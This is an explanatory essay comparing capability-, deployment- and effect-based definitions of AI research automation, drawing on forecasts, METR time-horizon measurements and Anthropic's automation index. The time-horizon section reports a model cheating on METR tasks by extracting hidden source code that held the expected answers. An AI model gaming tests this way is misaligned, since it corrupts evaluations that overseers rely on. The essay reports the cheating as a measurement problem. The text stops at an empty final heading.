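# Capability-based, deployment-based and effect-based definitions of AI research automation

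## What can it mean to say that AI research has been automated?

AI research automation is the use of AI systems to do the work of improving AI systems. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to 1964, when the computer scientist I. J. Good wrote that the first machine smarter than a human would cause an "intelligence explosion". The companies that build the most advanced models now use them in their own research, and OpenAI has announced that it aims to build a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028.

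Someone who calls AI research automated may mean that a system could do the researchers' work, that laboratories have handed the work over to it, or that AI now improves faster because of it. These need not happen together or in that order.

### What AI researchers do

AI research is the scientific and engineering work that improves AI systems. Toner and colleagues divide it roughly into two jobs. Research scientists propose hypotheses, design experiments, try to explain unexpected results and decide which ideas get computing time. Research engineers write the code for experiments, monitor them for crashes, look for bugs and efficiency gains, and assemble data sets. The two jobs overlap a good deal in practice.

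Suppose a researcher suspects that a model would learn more from the same text if it were trained on the easier passages first. She has to design a test small enough to fit her budget, write the code, run it on a cluster of specialised chips, and compare the result with a run that used the ordinary order. She then has to judge whether the difference is real and whether it would hold in a model a hundred times larger, and she can't settle this from any single number. Ideas that pass go into the next big training run, the long computation that produces a new model. The new model's behaviour raises new questions, and the cycle starts again.

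Writing code is one stage of that cycle, and some of the figures that companies publish measure only that stage. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, pointed out that this increase does not mean Anthropic did eight times as much research.

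Progress also depends on raising money, hiring people, and buying or renting hardware, and no researcher, human or artificial, can supply these things by working harder. Of these inputs, computing power comes up most in debates about automation. Laboratories use training compute to produce the final model and experiment compute to test ideas beforehand. If a laboratory suddenly had ten times as many researchers, it would have ten times as many ideas to test on the same chips.

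### How to tell that AI is improving

A laboratory can get a better model by using more computing power or better methods. Algorithmic progress is improvement in methods that lets the same computing power yield a more capable model. Researchers can measure it by fixing a target for the training loss (roughly, how badly the model predicts its training data) and finding how much computing power it takes to reach that target. If last year's methods needed 100 units and this year's need 50, the methods have become twice as efficient.

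Effective compute puts the two routes into one quantity:

effective compute = training compute × algorithmic efficiency

A claim that AI has "doubled progress" has to specify which kind of progress it means. Suppose, for illustration, that training compute and algorithmic efficiency each grow fourfold in a year, so that effective compute, their product, grows sixteenfold. If AI then doubles the pace of algorithmic progress but does not affect the supply of chips, efficiency grows sixteenfold a year, training compute still grows fourfold, and effective compute grows 64-fold. Because this growth compounds, the two rates should be compared by their exponents. Since 16 is 4² and 64 is 4³, overall progress is one and a half times as fast, even though algorithmic progress is twice as fast.

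Effective compute describes what goes into a model. Researchers measure what comes out with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research organisation Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks into a single score per model. Anthropic keeps an internal version called AECI. The two indices may measure slightly different abilities. Todd's best guess in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* is that Anthropic's index contains more coding and agentic tasks (in which a model acts over many steps), while mathematics accounts for more of the change in the top scores on Epoch's.

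A steeper line on such an index shows that models are improving faster, but not why. In *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026), Epoch AI found strong evidence of acceleration in three of the four capability metrics it examined, and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Reasoning models are an advance in method, and the line would look the same whether the people who developed them had a great deal of help from AI or hardly any.

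### Three definitions

Under the *capability-based definition*, AI research has been automated when an AI system can do a specified part of researchers' work, whether or not anyone uses it for that. Under the *deployment-based definition*, it has been automated when laboratories give that part of the work to AI systems in place of people. Under the *effect-based definition*, it has been automated when AI progress is measurably faster than it would be without AI's contribution.

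Capability, deployment and effect can come at different times, as they might when a bakery automates the shaping of loaves. First, an engineer builds a machine that can shape loaves as well as a baker can. Later, the bakery buys one and takes its bakers off shaping. Later still, the bakery may produce more bread than it would have without the machine. But if the oven was already full every night, faster shaping only makes the dough wait longer. The bakery might also have raised its output years earlier, without replacing anyone, by giving every baker a better knife. The machine's effect is hard to measure because output may have risen since last year for another reason, such as a second oven. This year's output therefore has to be compared with what the bakery would have made this year without the machine, which can't be observed.

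Another distinction is between assistance, which speeds up people who still direct the work, and autonomy, where the system does the work without them. Assistance alone can meet the effect-based definition if it is good enough and enough people use it. The deployment-based definition requires more than assistance, because a laboratory that gives work to AI *in place of* people needs a system that can work without their direction.

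Each definition also requires a different kind of evidence. Outsiders can get some evidence of a released model's capability by testing it on research tasks. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that public benchmarks are informative about capability but cannot show how much AI speeds up AI development, which requires evidence from inside the companies. The public therefore depends on what companies choose to disclose when applying the deployment-based and effect-based definitions.

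Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, make a similar distinction for artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people across most valuable work. They separate technical capability, operational deployment and societal transformation. Their third stage goes further than the effect-based definition here, which covers the pace of AI progress but not its effects on the rest of the world. They judge that much of the apparent disagreement about when such AI will arrive comes from people having different targets in mind, though forecasters who share a definition and look at the same data still reach very different conclusions.

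### One company, three answers

In the autumn of 2026, these definitions gave very different answers for Anthropic. METR spent eleven weeks examining the company's research and concluded that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own, according to a summary by co-founder Sam McCandlish reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). So Anthropic had not reached a capability-based milestone that covers all of the work.

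Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that, by Anthropic's own count, Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. "Leading" means that Claude completes most of a task from a general instruction while a human supervises. Claude did not work fully autonomously in any area that Anthropic measured. By this count, Anthropic had reached a deployment-based milestone set at AI leading a quarter of the work, but not one set at full autonomy.

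METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR's best guess was that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, as METR disclosed at the start of its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). But if the estimate is even roughly right, Anthropic had met the effect-based definition.

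All three findings can be true together because AI can speed up a laboratory by helping hundreds of people each get more done, before any system can replace one of them. In more than 90 percent of Anthropic's AI research, Claude at least collaborated with people, doing large portions of a task under close direction. Staff told METR that research advanced mainly through this kind of help and much less through fully autonomous work.

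Research might accelerate substantially before AI has fully automated it, which is easy to miss when full automation is treated as the event to watch for. METR (2026) argued in May that a risk report Anthropic had published in February overlooked this possibility. The choice of definition also matters in practice, because Anthropic's safety policy contains a threshold for AI-assisted research that doubles the pace of progress. On 10 November the company stated that it had met the threshold, though Zinner (2026) notes in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that it based this conclusion on its expectations of future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models.

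### A definition that covers all three

Some writers do not separate these senses. *When AI Builds AI*, by Toner and colleagues, came out of a closed workshop that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, held in July 2025 for people from AI companies, government, academia and civil society. It applies the term "automated AI R&D" to any use of AI that accelerates progress in AI research, which combines deployment (the use of AI) with effect (the acceleration). Capability enters the definition at "full automation", the far end of the paper's scale, where AI systems drive the entire process and so must be capable of doing so. Toner and colleagues also choose not to distinguish cases where AI augments researchers from cases where it replaces them, arguing that real workflows mix the two in complicated ways.

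CSET's definition was a sensible choice for a workshop that had to bring people of very different outlooks into one conversation, but it gives odd results at the edges. CSET cites a notable study in which AI tools slowed software developers down in some cases. A laboratory full of such tools would rank high on any measure of use, yet by CSET's wording it would have automated nothing, because nothing went faster. The same wording would count a coding assistant that made everyone 3 percent faster, but not an unused model that could run a whole research programme.

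Each of the three senses corresponds to a different measure proposed by Toner and colleagues. They recommend benchmarks of research tasks as leading indicators, which change before the event of concern, because capabilities precede adoption. Records of how companies use AI are trailing indicators, slower but closer to real work. To find out whether research has sped up, they suggest measuring how fast training methods improve. However, they knew of no benchmarks for the most demanding parts of the work, coming up with ideas and setting a research strategy, and they warn that signs of progress there may appear only shortly before full automation.

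Participants in the workshop who had strong views about where automating AI research leads tended to expect either rapid progress towards very advanced systems or slower progress that levels off early. They kept talking past one another because they had different mechanisms in mind. Toner and colleagues sketch four such mechanisms.

In the "explosion" picture, AI takes over a growing fraction of research, the productivity boost climbs from perhaps 20 percent to tenfold and then a thousandfold, and faster progress removes each bottleneck soon after it appears. The "fizzle" picture starts the same way, but the returns to computing power and other research inputs are too low for improvements to keep compounding, so laboratories end up with highly automated research and models that have stopped getting much better. A third picture applies Amdahl's law from computer science, under which speeding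 up some parts of a system helps less and less as the remaining parts come to limit its overall speed. If half of research time goes on work that AI cannot speed up, even completing the other half instantly only doubles the overall rate. In the last picture, the "expanding pie", progress may be very rapid, but people stay central to it because researchers keep discovering that further progress needs a new kind of contribution that AI cannot yet make.

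The three definitions relate differently in each of these scenarios. In the explosion, capability, deployment and effect all increase together. In the fizzle, AI is deployed but has no lasting effect. In the expanding pie, AI can have a large effect while full automation keeps getting further away, because the list of things researchers do keeps growing.

Anthropic's doubled pace, measured more than a year after the workshop, is as consistent with an expanding pie as with the early part of an explosion. It is also consistent with Amdahl's law, provided that AI can speed up more than half of the work, so it does not settle which view is right. Toner and colleagues expected this sort of difficulty, since each side can explain evidence that seems to go against it. When models struggle to operate a mouse and keyboard, people who expect slow progress see a limit of the models' intelligence, while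 people who expect fast progress see clumsy software that someone will soon fix. When the share of automated tasks rises, those who expect fast progress see momentum. Sceptics reply that AI has so far taken the tasks that are unusually easy to describe and check, and that finishing those quickly only means reaching the next bottleneck sooner.

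## When could a system do researchers' work?

The claim that a system could do researchers' work is a prediction about what would happen if a laboratory used it. The prediction can be true before anyone has tried the system, just as a bridge can be strong enough for a forty-tonne lorry before one has crossed it. But it is neither true nor false until someone specifies which work the system has to do, how much it may cost, and how long its users have to adapt to it.

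The work might be research engineering alone, or it might also include choosing experiments, as research scientists do. Cost matters because a system might match a good engineer only by using more computing power than any laboratory would pay for. It is harder to specify how much adaptation to allow. An engineer who has looked after the same cluster for years knows much that nobody has written down. A model might fail at her job today but manage it after working beside her for a month, so whether it "can do" the job today depends on whether the definition allows that month.

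Some forecasters and safety researchers describe a job that the system must master. Others ask how much the system would speed up the existing staff, or how much progress a laboratory would lose if its staff left.

### Mastering a job

*AI 2027*, a scenario of AI development that forecasters published in April 2025, includes a milestone called the *superhuman coder*, a system that can do "any coding tasks that the best AGI company engineer does", but much faster and more cheaply. (An AGI company is one that is trying to build artificial general intelligence.) *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) requires that the company be able to use 5 percent of its computing budget to run 30 times as many agents (copies of the system that each work through tasks) as it has human research engineers. Each agent must also, on average, finish the coding tasks involved in AI research 30 times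 as fast as the company's best engineer. These tasks include implementing experiments, but not coming up with them or prioritizing them.

This is a very high bar. To meet it, a company with 200 research engineers would need to be able to run 6,000 agents, each working 30 times as fast as its best engineer. Together, the agents would match 180,000 copies of that engineer. A system that could replace each of the 200 engineers with the equal of the best one would fall short by a factor of 900.

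The *superhuman AI researcher* must meet the same speed and number requirements, but for "the job of the best human AI researcher", which includes choosing experiments and interpreting the results. Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025), in *Takeoff Forecast*, separate the two milestones because they expect coding to be easier to automate. Developers have plenty of code to train a model on, and it is easier to check whether code passes its tests than whether an experiment was worth running. In their main scenario, leading human scientists direct large teams of coding agents for a while. They give a 15 percent chance that the first superhuman coder would already be a superhuman researcher, partly because people are bad at predicting which skills will be hard to automate. Both milestones describe ability alone, and Kokotajlo and Lifland separately estimate how much each would speed up algorithmic progress.

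These numbers make the boundary between coding and research look sharper than it is. When a scientist asks for software to run faster, someone has to decide which approach to try first, how to divide the work and how to fit the parts back together. Much of that is prioritization, though good engineers would consider it part of their job. The two documents also set slightly different head counts. Lifland and Jurkovic require 30 agents per research engineer, while Kokotajlo and Lifland require 30 per researcher.

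### Speeding up the staff

In *A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D labor acceleration* (2024), AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt proposes ranking AI systems by how much they speed up labor, which requires no list of tasks. A "3x AI" is as useful to an AI company for making more powerful AI as "having its employees run" three times faster. The baseline is employees who have only the AI systems that were public in January 2023.

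Greenblatt also specifies that the company may spend as much on running the AI as it spends on salaries. The company gets a reasonable time, such as six months, to fit the AI into its work, and it must use the AI widely. But it may not use that time to train the model further or find better ways to draw out its abilities.

Greenblatt guessed that a 3x AI would feel about as smart as a rather junior engineer, though unusually fast, persistent and knowledgeable. A 10x AI would feel like a median engineer at a top AI company. He places "Top-human-Expert-Dominating AI" above that. It would beat the best human experts at virtually every task people can do remotely, while working at least twice as fast and costing no more than five times as much. The top of the scale is AI far beyond human ability. He later wished he had added a level for full automation of AI research, which he would probably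 put below expert-dominating AI.

He chose labor speed-up over the speed of progress because he wanted a measure of the system that depends as little as possible on its surroundings. When experiment compute is scarce, the same AI speeds up progress less. For a rough conversion, he assumes that two fifths of AI progress comes from software, and that AI speeds up only this part. If a shortage of compute cancels a fraction *b* of the gain, then a labor speed-up of *L* gives:

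overall speed-up = 2/5 × [1 + (*L* − 1)(1 − *b*)] + 3/5

With *L* = 3 and *b* = 0.25, AI progress becomes 1.6 times as fast. It becomes 1.8 times as fast if there is no shortage, and 1.4 times as fast if the shortage cancels half the gain. The same level of capability can therefore have quite different effects.

The scale leaves unclear what counts as employees' labor. Companies train reasoning models partly on data and grades from other models. A commenter on Greenblatt's post pointed out that a company might be unable to build reasoning models without this help, however fast its staff worked, so an unremarkable model that graded answers might already count as more than a 2x AI. Greenblatt replied that he meant only work that employees might do or would typically do. But that definition could exclude an AI that sped up progress dramatically by mass-producing training environments while giving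 little help with employees' normal work. One suggested fix was to count a system if it either doubles employees' labor or makes overall AI progress more than 1.5 times as fast, which would add an effect-based test to a capability level.

### Removing the staff

Ajeya Cotra, who writes about AI forecasting on the blog Planned Obsolescence, defines automation by what would happen if the people left. She counts AI research as fully automated if the leading company could have "fired all its members of technical staff" and its technical progress on relevant benchmarks would slow by less than 25 percent. She calls that figure "pretty arbitrary" and places it on a longer scale. Let *R* be the company's current rate of progress, *R*(AI) the rate if all the people left, and *R*(human) the rate if the company gave up its AI. Her milestones are then:

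- *Adequacy*: *R*(AI) > 0. AI makes some progress on its own, however slowly.
- *Parity*: *R*(AI) > *R*(human). Losing the AI would slow progress more than losing the people.
- *Full automation*: *R*(AI) > 0.75 × *R*.
- *Supremacy*: *R*(AI) > *R*. Progress would speed up if the people left.

Cotra compares supremacy to chess, where a human partner can now do no better than defer to the computer on every move.

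The loss from removing people and the loss from removing machines need not add up to 100 percent. In Cotra's example of farming, yields would probably fall by well over 90 percent without machines and by 100 percent without people, because tractors do not run farms on their own. Machines therefore multiply farming output more than tenfold but are still not adequate at farming. Similarly, the progress multiplier in AI research, *R* / *R*(human), which is the rate of AI progress with AI's help divided by the rate without it, could become very large while *R*(AI) stayed at zero.

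Cotra puts full automation somewhat beyond parity. A laboratory that would slow by 60 percent without its people and by 70 percent without its AI has reached parity but is a long way from full automation. She acknowledges that her definition could be more precise. It doesn't set a budget for the AI or specify how long after the staff leave to measure progress. A laboratory might keep making progress for weeks from experiments already running, so an early measurement would overstate what AI could do alone.

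Greenblatt and Cotra both define an ability by the effect it *would* have, so their capability-based definitions overlap with the effect-based one. The effect-based definition compares a laboratory's actual progress with that of an imagined laboratory without AI. Greenblatt instead imagines a laboratory that has had six months to put the AI to good use, and Cotra imagines one without staff. An unused model can therefore be a 10x AI even though it has sped up nothing. The overlap is greatest at parity, because measuring AI's actual effect also requires estimating *R*(human), the rate of progress without AI.

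### Measuring ability by the length of tasks

The best-known measure of how much research work AI can do is METR's *time horizon*. It is the length of task, in the time a human expert needs, at which a model should succeed with a given probability. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR has a set of more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It pays skilled professionals to attempt most of them and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs the model six times on each task and fits a logistic curve, which falls from near certain success on short tasks to near certain failure on long ones:

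probability of success = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^*β*)

Here *t* is the time the task takes a human, and *β* sets how steeply the curve falls. When *t* equals *h*, the probability is one half, so *h* is the 50 percent time horizon.

The answer depends heavily on how reliable the system must be. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50 percent horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes in December 2025, but an 80 percent horizon of only 27 minutes. It would therefore count as able to do a two-hour task if a 50 percent success rate were enough, but not if 80 percent were required.

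A time horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long an agent can work unattended. Agents typically finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. A time horizon also does not translate directly into the working hours of a laboratory's staff, because METR's professionals come to each task without background, like a new hire or a freelancer. Someone who already knew the code would often need less time.

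To find the midpoint of the curve, METR needs tasks that the model often fails, and in 2026 it began to run out of them. In January, METR (2026) increased the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. In its progress report for February, METR described the expanded set as nearly saturated. In May, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

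Cheating made the readings less certain still. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and detected more cheating than in any public model it had evaluated with the same basic set-up. In one task, for example, the model extracted hidden source code that contained details of the expected answer. The result depended almost entirely on how METR treated these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | 50 percent time horizon | 95 percent confidence interval |
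|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | none given |

METR considered none of these figures robust. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol would not enable fully automated AI research, based on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. This conclusion was plausible, but it rested more on expert judgment than on the time horizon. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) also places the model below the company's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish its post, though it says OpenAI's review did not change its conclusions.

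### Two unpublished research questions

METR chooses tasks with clear success criteria that a program can check, which leaves out much of what research scientists do. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tried to test the missing part with "shadow evaluations". They give an agent the central question of a good paper that is not yet public, and the paper's authors grade the agent's answer as they would grade a conference submission. The agent cannot look up the findings, and the graders have spent months on the question.

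They used two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was about detecting when the data given to a model that makes predictions from tables have shifted from what it was built to handle. For each question, an agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 to spend on its own model usage, further credits for experiments, a computer and web access.

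The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty chip set-ups, ran hundreds of experiments and typeset their papers. People fixed a bug in the software around the model, provided credentials, extended the deadline by a day and asked for a more readable rewrite. Kirgis et al. had surveyed colleagues beforehand, and most expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not resolve, so the engineering went better than predicted. But the graders rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

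Both agents began with sensible hypotheses, close to the authors' own early ideas, but gave them up after small tests on hand-picked or artificial data. The agent working on personas planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after 5. The other agent tried and rejected six approaches in the first 14 hours, then wrote a paper arguing that the kind of signal it was looking for did not exist. Viet Nguyen, who graded the paper, called that conclusion "a huge leap". Automated reviewing tools had flagged many of the faults that the human graders later found, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. Both finished with more than half of the $3,000 unspent.

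Kirgis and colleagues repeated the data-shift experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own agent software. Again, the agent's experiments were too small and it made no original contribution, though it did find a realistic data set. This time it used up its budget in just over two days, with nearly a hundred hours of its allotted time left.

The sample is very small, and the graders knew that an AI had written the papers. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. Bias alone seems unlikely to explain the rejections, since the automated reviews raised many of the same objections. The test may have contributed to the weak papers, because the agents had to submit something and could not report that they had failed.

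The results also apply only to models of mid-2026. Kirgis and colleagues could not test Anthropic's strongest model because the company had deliberately limited its abilities in frontier AI research. Newer models have followed, including Claude Opus 5.5, which is listed among the evaluations in METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. METR's inquiry at Anthropic, which covered unreleased models, supported the same conclusion. However, METR did see "some signs that fully autonomous contributions will play a larger role soon", as quoted in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* in The Indian Express.

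How close these agents came to automating research depends on the definition. They clearly fell short of a superhuman AI researcher. They could do the coding, but the experiments did not test whether they could code 30 times as fast as a company's best engineer. On Greenblatt's scale they might rank fairly high, because a scientist who supplied the missing judgment and left the engineering to them could get much more done. Adequacy is the hardest to judge. The graders found a few minor results of interest, and adequacy requires only *some* progress. Cotra thinks today's agents would "get catastrophically stuck" within weeks if all the people left, but she would not be entirely shocked to learn that AI had already reached adequacy.

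### Testing before deployment

The main advantage of a capability-based definition is that people can apply it before a laboratory relies on the system. METR published its verdict on GPT-5.6 Sol without waiting to see whether OpenAI's researchers would delegate their work to it. If testers find a dangerous ability at that stage, there may still be time to prepare.

However, the easiest tests to run use well-specified tasks. METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and that their performance drops substantially when it grades their work as a whole instead of with an automatic score. Lifland and Jurkovic list what a system with top marks on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks, would still need to do to be a superhuman coder. It would have to handle code of more than 500,000 lines, work from a vague description without ready-made feedback such as tests, keep several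 connected projects going, and do all this fast and cheaply enough. They estimated how many months of progress, at the 2024 rate, it would take to close each gap. For working without such feedback, Lifland estimated 6 months, Jurkovic 3, and the professional forecasters they consulted 18. People could therefore still disagree widely about a system's underlying ability even if it had a perfect benchmark score.

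Well-specified tasks may also resemble the real work more than critics assume. Kirgis and colleagues point out that nobody outside the companies can say how much of frontier AI development depends on open-ended research and how much consists of raising a well-defined score. If most of it is raising scores, agents that fail to write a good conference paper might still be able to do much of what a laboratory needs.

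Labor speed-up is hard to test because it depends on how people use the system, so companies often ask their staff to estimate it. METR criticised a survey used in Anthropic's February risk report for its sample size, coarse questions and framing, and said its own earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. In informal polls in October, Anthropic employees estimated that the company's latest internal model made them about twelve times as productive, which at face value would put the model above Greenblatt's 10x level. According to Infobae, METR treated the answers as very weak evidence because employees had put little effort into them and one person's gain does not carry over to the whole company.

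Testing for Cotra's milestones would require a more drastic experiment, in which a company sent its researchers home and watched what its AI did without them. A shadow evaluation does this on a small scale by removing people from a single project, though people still choose the question. No company is likely to run the full experiment when AI first becomes adequate, because it would give up nearly all its progress to learn that AI could make a little on its own. Cotra notes that it will therefore be hard to tell when AI reaches adequacy.

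## When have laboratories handed research work to AI?

Tests can show whether AI is capable of research work, but only a laboratory's own records show whether the laboratory has deployed it. Those records need careful reading because a laboratory can use AI in its research to three different degrees.

A researcher might want to know whether a model learns more when it trains on easier passages first. In *use*, she asks an AI system for the code that sorts the passages, checks it, and runs the experiment herself. In *delegation*, she describes her hypothesis and budget, leaves the system to write the code and run the experiment, and reads the results the next morning. *Replacement* occurs when the laboratory employs fewer engineers to run such experiments than it otherwise would have.

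Delegation meets the deployment-based definition, since the system does a task that a person would have done. It does not always lead to replacement, because the researcher may spend the time she saves on a second experiment. Replacement can happen without delegation if, for example, coding assistants make each engineer twice as productive and a laboratory hires half as many, even though a person still directs every task.

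### Shares of code

Companies often describe their use of AI by the share of code it writes. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude had written more than 80 percent of the code the company merged in May, up from low single digits before February 2025. The Decoder put the share at over 90 percent in its headline about the announcement. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told investors in April 2025 that well over 30 percent of the company's new code involved accepted AI suggestions, up from about 25 percent.

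These figures measure the use of AI, and an engineer can use it without delegating anything, for example by accepting suggestions a few lines at a time. Anthropic's share probably includes a good deal of delegated work, since its agents can now write and run whole programs, but the figure doesn't distinguish a file that an engineer dictated step by step from one that Claude produced overnight. People also still read much of what Claude writes. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reported that human code review had become the constraint inside the company. Google's figure also covered all of the company's software, much of which has nothing to do with AI research.

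The share of code written by AI covers only one stage of research. It also gives a thousand lines of routine tests a hundred times the weight of a ten-line change that improved a model.

AI's share of code can rise even while people write more code than before. At Anthropic, code merged per contributor has risen eightfold since 2021–2024, when people wrote nearly all of it. If Claude wrote 80 percent of the larger amount, people wrote the other 20 percent, which is 1.6 times the earlier total. Each contributor would then have been writing 60 percent more code by hand than in the earlier period. People would be writing less than they used to only if Claude's share were above 87.5 percent. This calculation assumes that both of Anthropic's figures count the same code, which they may not, but it shows that AI's share of code is weak evidence of whether AI has taken work away from people.

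### Anthropic's automation index

A better measure would cover all of research and record who directs each part. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* proposed a way to build one. O*NET is a database of about 1,000 occupations in the United States that economists use to study automation. Its task descriptions are too broad for this purpose. For example, one task it lists for computer research scientists is to "analyze problems to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software", which could describe almost anything an AI engineer does.

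Epoch AI's researchers drew up a list of more than sixty narrower tasks in six categories. The category for running things, for example, includes watching a training run and catching problems as they emerge. They split a task further whenever AI might plausibly automate its parts at very different times. They then rated how far current AI automates each task, on a scale that Anthropic later adopted:

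| Level | Name | Who does what |
|---|---|---|
| AL0 | Not used | AI adds nothing |
| AL1 | Marginal | AI occasionally helps with looking things up, brainstorming or polishing a write-up |
| AL2 | Assists | AI speeds up or improves parts of the task; a person does most of the driving and reviews everything |
| AL3 | Collaborates | AI does large parts under close direction; a person makes the decisions and joins the parts together |
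| AL4 | Leads | AI completes most of the task from a general request; a person supervises, corrects and approves |
| AL5 | Autonomous | AI does the whole task with little or no human involvement |

Levels AL1 to AL3 describe use of AI, and AL4 and AL5 describe delegation to it. The scale doesn't cover replacement because it rates how a task gets done, not how many people the laboratory employs. Epoch AI's researchers called their ratings "quite subjective" and hoped others would find better ways to make them.

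In September 2026, Anthropic published the Anthropic R&D Automation Index, which it called a prototype, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. 凤凰网's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes the procedure. Anthropic sampled about 15,000 model-development tasks from its internal work records, Slack messages and other documents from July 2026. It arranged them in a hierarchy of 542 categories, 378 of them at the most detailed level. Claude then investigated how people and AI carried out each kind of work, and a separate Claude model judged its level of automation.

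The share of work at AL4 thus rose from under 1 percent in February to 26 percent in August. In August, more than 90 percent of work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5. Mint describes an AI system at AL5 as one that would identify a problem, work out what to do about it, develop and test a solution, and deploy it, all without human involvement. Epoch AI's wording allows "little" involvement, so some work that Anthropic placed at AL4 might have counted as AL5 on the original scale.

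Anthropic also disclosed that in August about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on its most-used internal platform. This is evidence of large-scale delegation, since no staff could direct so many agents closely. But it does not measure the fraction of research that AI does, because thousands of those agents may have been working on unimportant tasks.

Comparing agents' hours with people's hours doesn't solve this problem, and the ratio varies enormously depending on which agents one counts. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that interactive agents, which employees direct, worked six hours in August for every hour that employees worked. If 30,000 agents ran around the clock, they would work about 5 million hours a week. Anthropic's employees, who number a little over 3,500, would work about 140,000 hours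 at 40 hours each, so the ratio would be 36 to 1. Both ratios can be right, because the second includes agents that run without an employee directing them. Neither ratio measures how much useful work an agent does in an hour.

### What the 26 percent measures

The index's 26 percent is the share of Anthropic's research work in tasks that Claude leads. AI's share of the total effort may be different, because people still do part of the work in those tasks and Claude does much of the work in tasks where it only collaborates. If, for illustration, AI contributed 90 percent of the effort at AL4, half at AL3 and a tenth below that, it would contribute about 57 percent of all effort, since 26 percent of the work is at AL4, 65 percent at AL3 and 9 percent at lower levels.

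The same invented proportions make the rise since February look less abrupt. If the tasks that Claude led in August had all been at AL3 six months earlier, AI's part of the effort would have grown from about 46 to 57 percent, while the share at AL4 went from almost nothing to 26 percent. Many tasks may have been just below the AL4 threshold and passed it at about the same time. The share at AL4 therefore isn't a good guide to how fast AI's total contribution grew. It still matters, because someone who only supervises can look after many more tasks at once than someone who directs each step.

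The result also depends on the weight given to each kind of work. If a laboratory has four kinds of work and AI leads only the repair of failed tests, which takes up 5 percent of staff time, then AI leads 25 percent of the work by category but 5 percent by time. Neither Mint nor Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports which weights Anthropic used. Weighting tasks by current staff hours would give automated work almost no weight, because people spend fewer hours on a task once AI leads it. Weighting them by the hours people would need without AI would produce a much higher figure.

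That second method can mislead when AI makes work take so little effort that people ask for more of it. If a laboratory's staff do 100 tasks and then hand AI 50 minor ones that nobody had bothered with, AI performs a third of all tasks, though it has taken over none of the original 100. There is some evidence of this at Anthropic. *How AI is Transforming Work at Anthropic*, an online summary of an earlier study of the company's staff, reports that people would not otherwise have done 27 percent of the work Claude helped them with. Some of this work fixed small annoyances, but some was exploratory work that had not been worth the effort before and may well be valuable research.

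Anthropic drew its list of tasks from July 2026, so it must have rated February in retrospect. If it used the same list for both months, new kinds of work cannot by themselves explain the rise. But the list would then describe the work a laboratory chooses to do when it has many agents, and might give little weight to work that took up much of people's time before then. Epoch AI raises the related difficulty that future systems may skip some human tasks, such as writing memos to colleagues, and may make progress in ways that a list of human tasks doesn't include.

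Anthropic's own models also did much of the rating. A Claude judge may rate Claude too highly, or may accept an agent's account of a task that a person had to rescue. It could also rate Claude too low if staff discuss an agent's failures on Slack but not its successes. According to Business Today, Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI's work. Researchers at a company could check for these errors by rating a random sample of the same tasks without seeing the model's ratings, then publishing how often they agreed. Without such a check, the rise from February to August is more reliable than the level of 26 percent, since a judge that overrates Claude equally in both months would inflate both figures. Even the rise would be suspect if the records from February were thinner. Anthropic plans to have outside evaluators working inside the company verify metrics of this kind.

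Anthropic would like other laboratories to publish comparable measurements, but it concedes that no standard method exists. For now, the laboratories' figures measure different things. OpenAI reported in September that its researchers use coding agents throughout the day, often in several sessions at once. This is evidence of use, but it does not show whether OpenAI has delegated more or less of its research than Anthropic has.

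### Has AI taken the place of staff?

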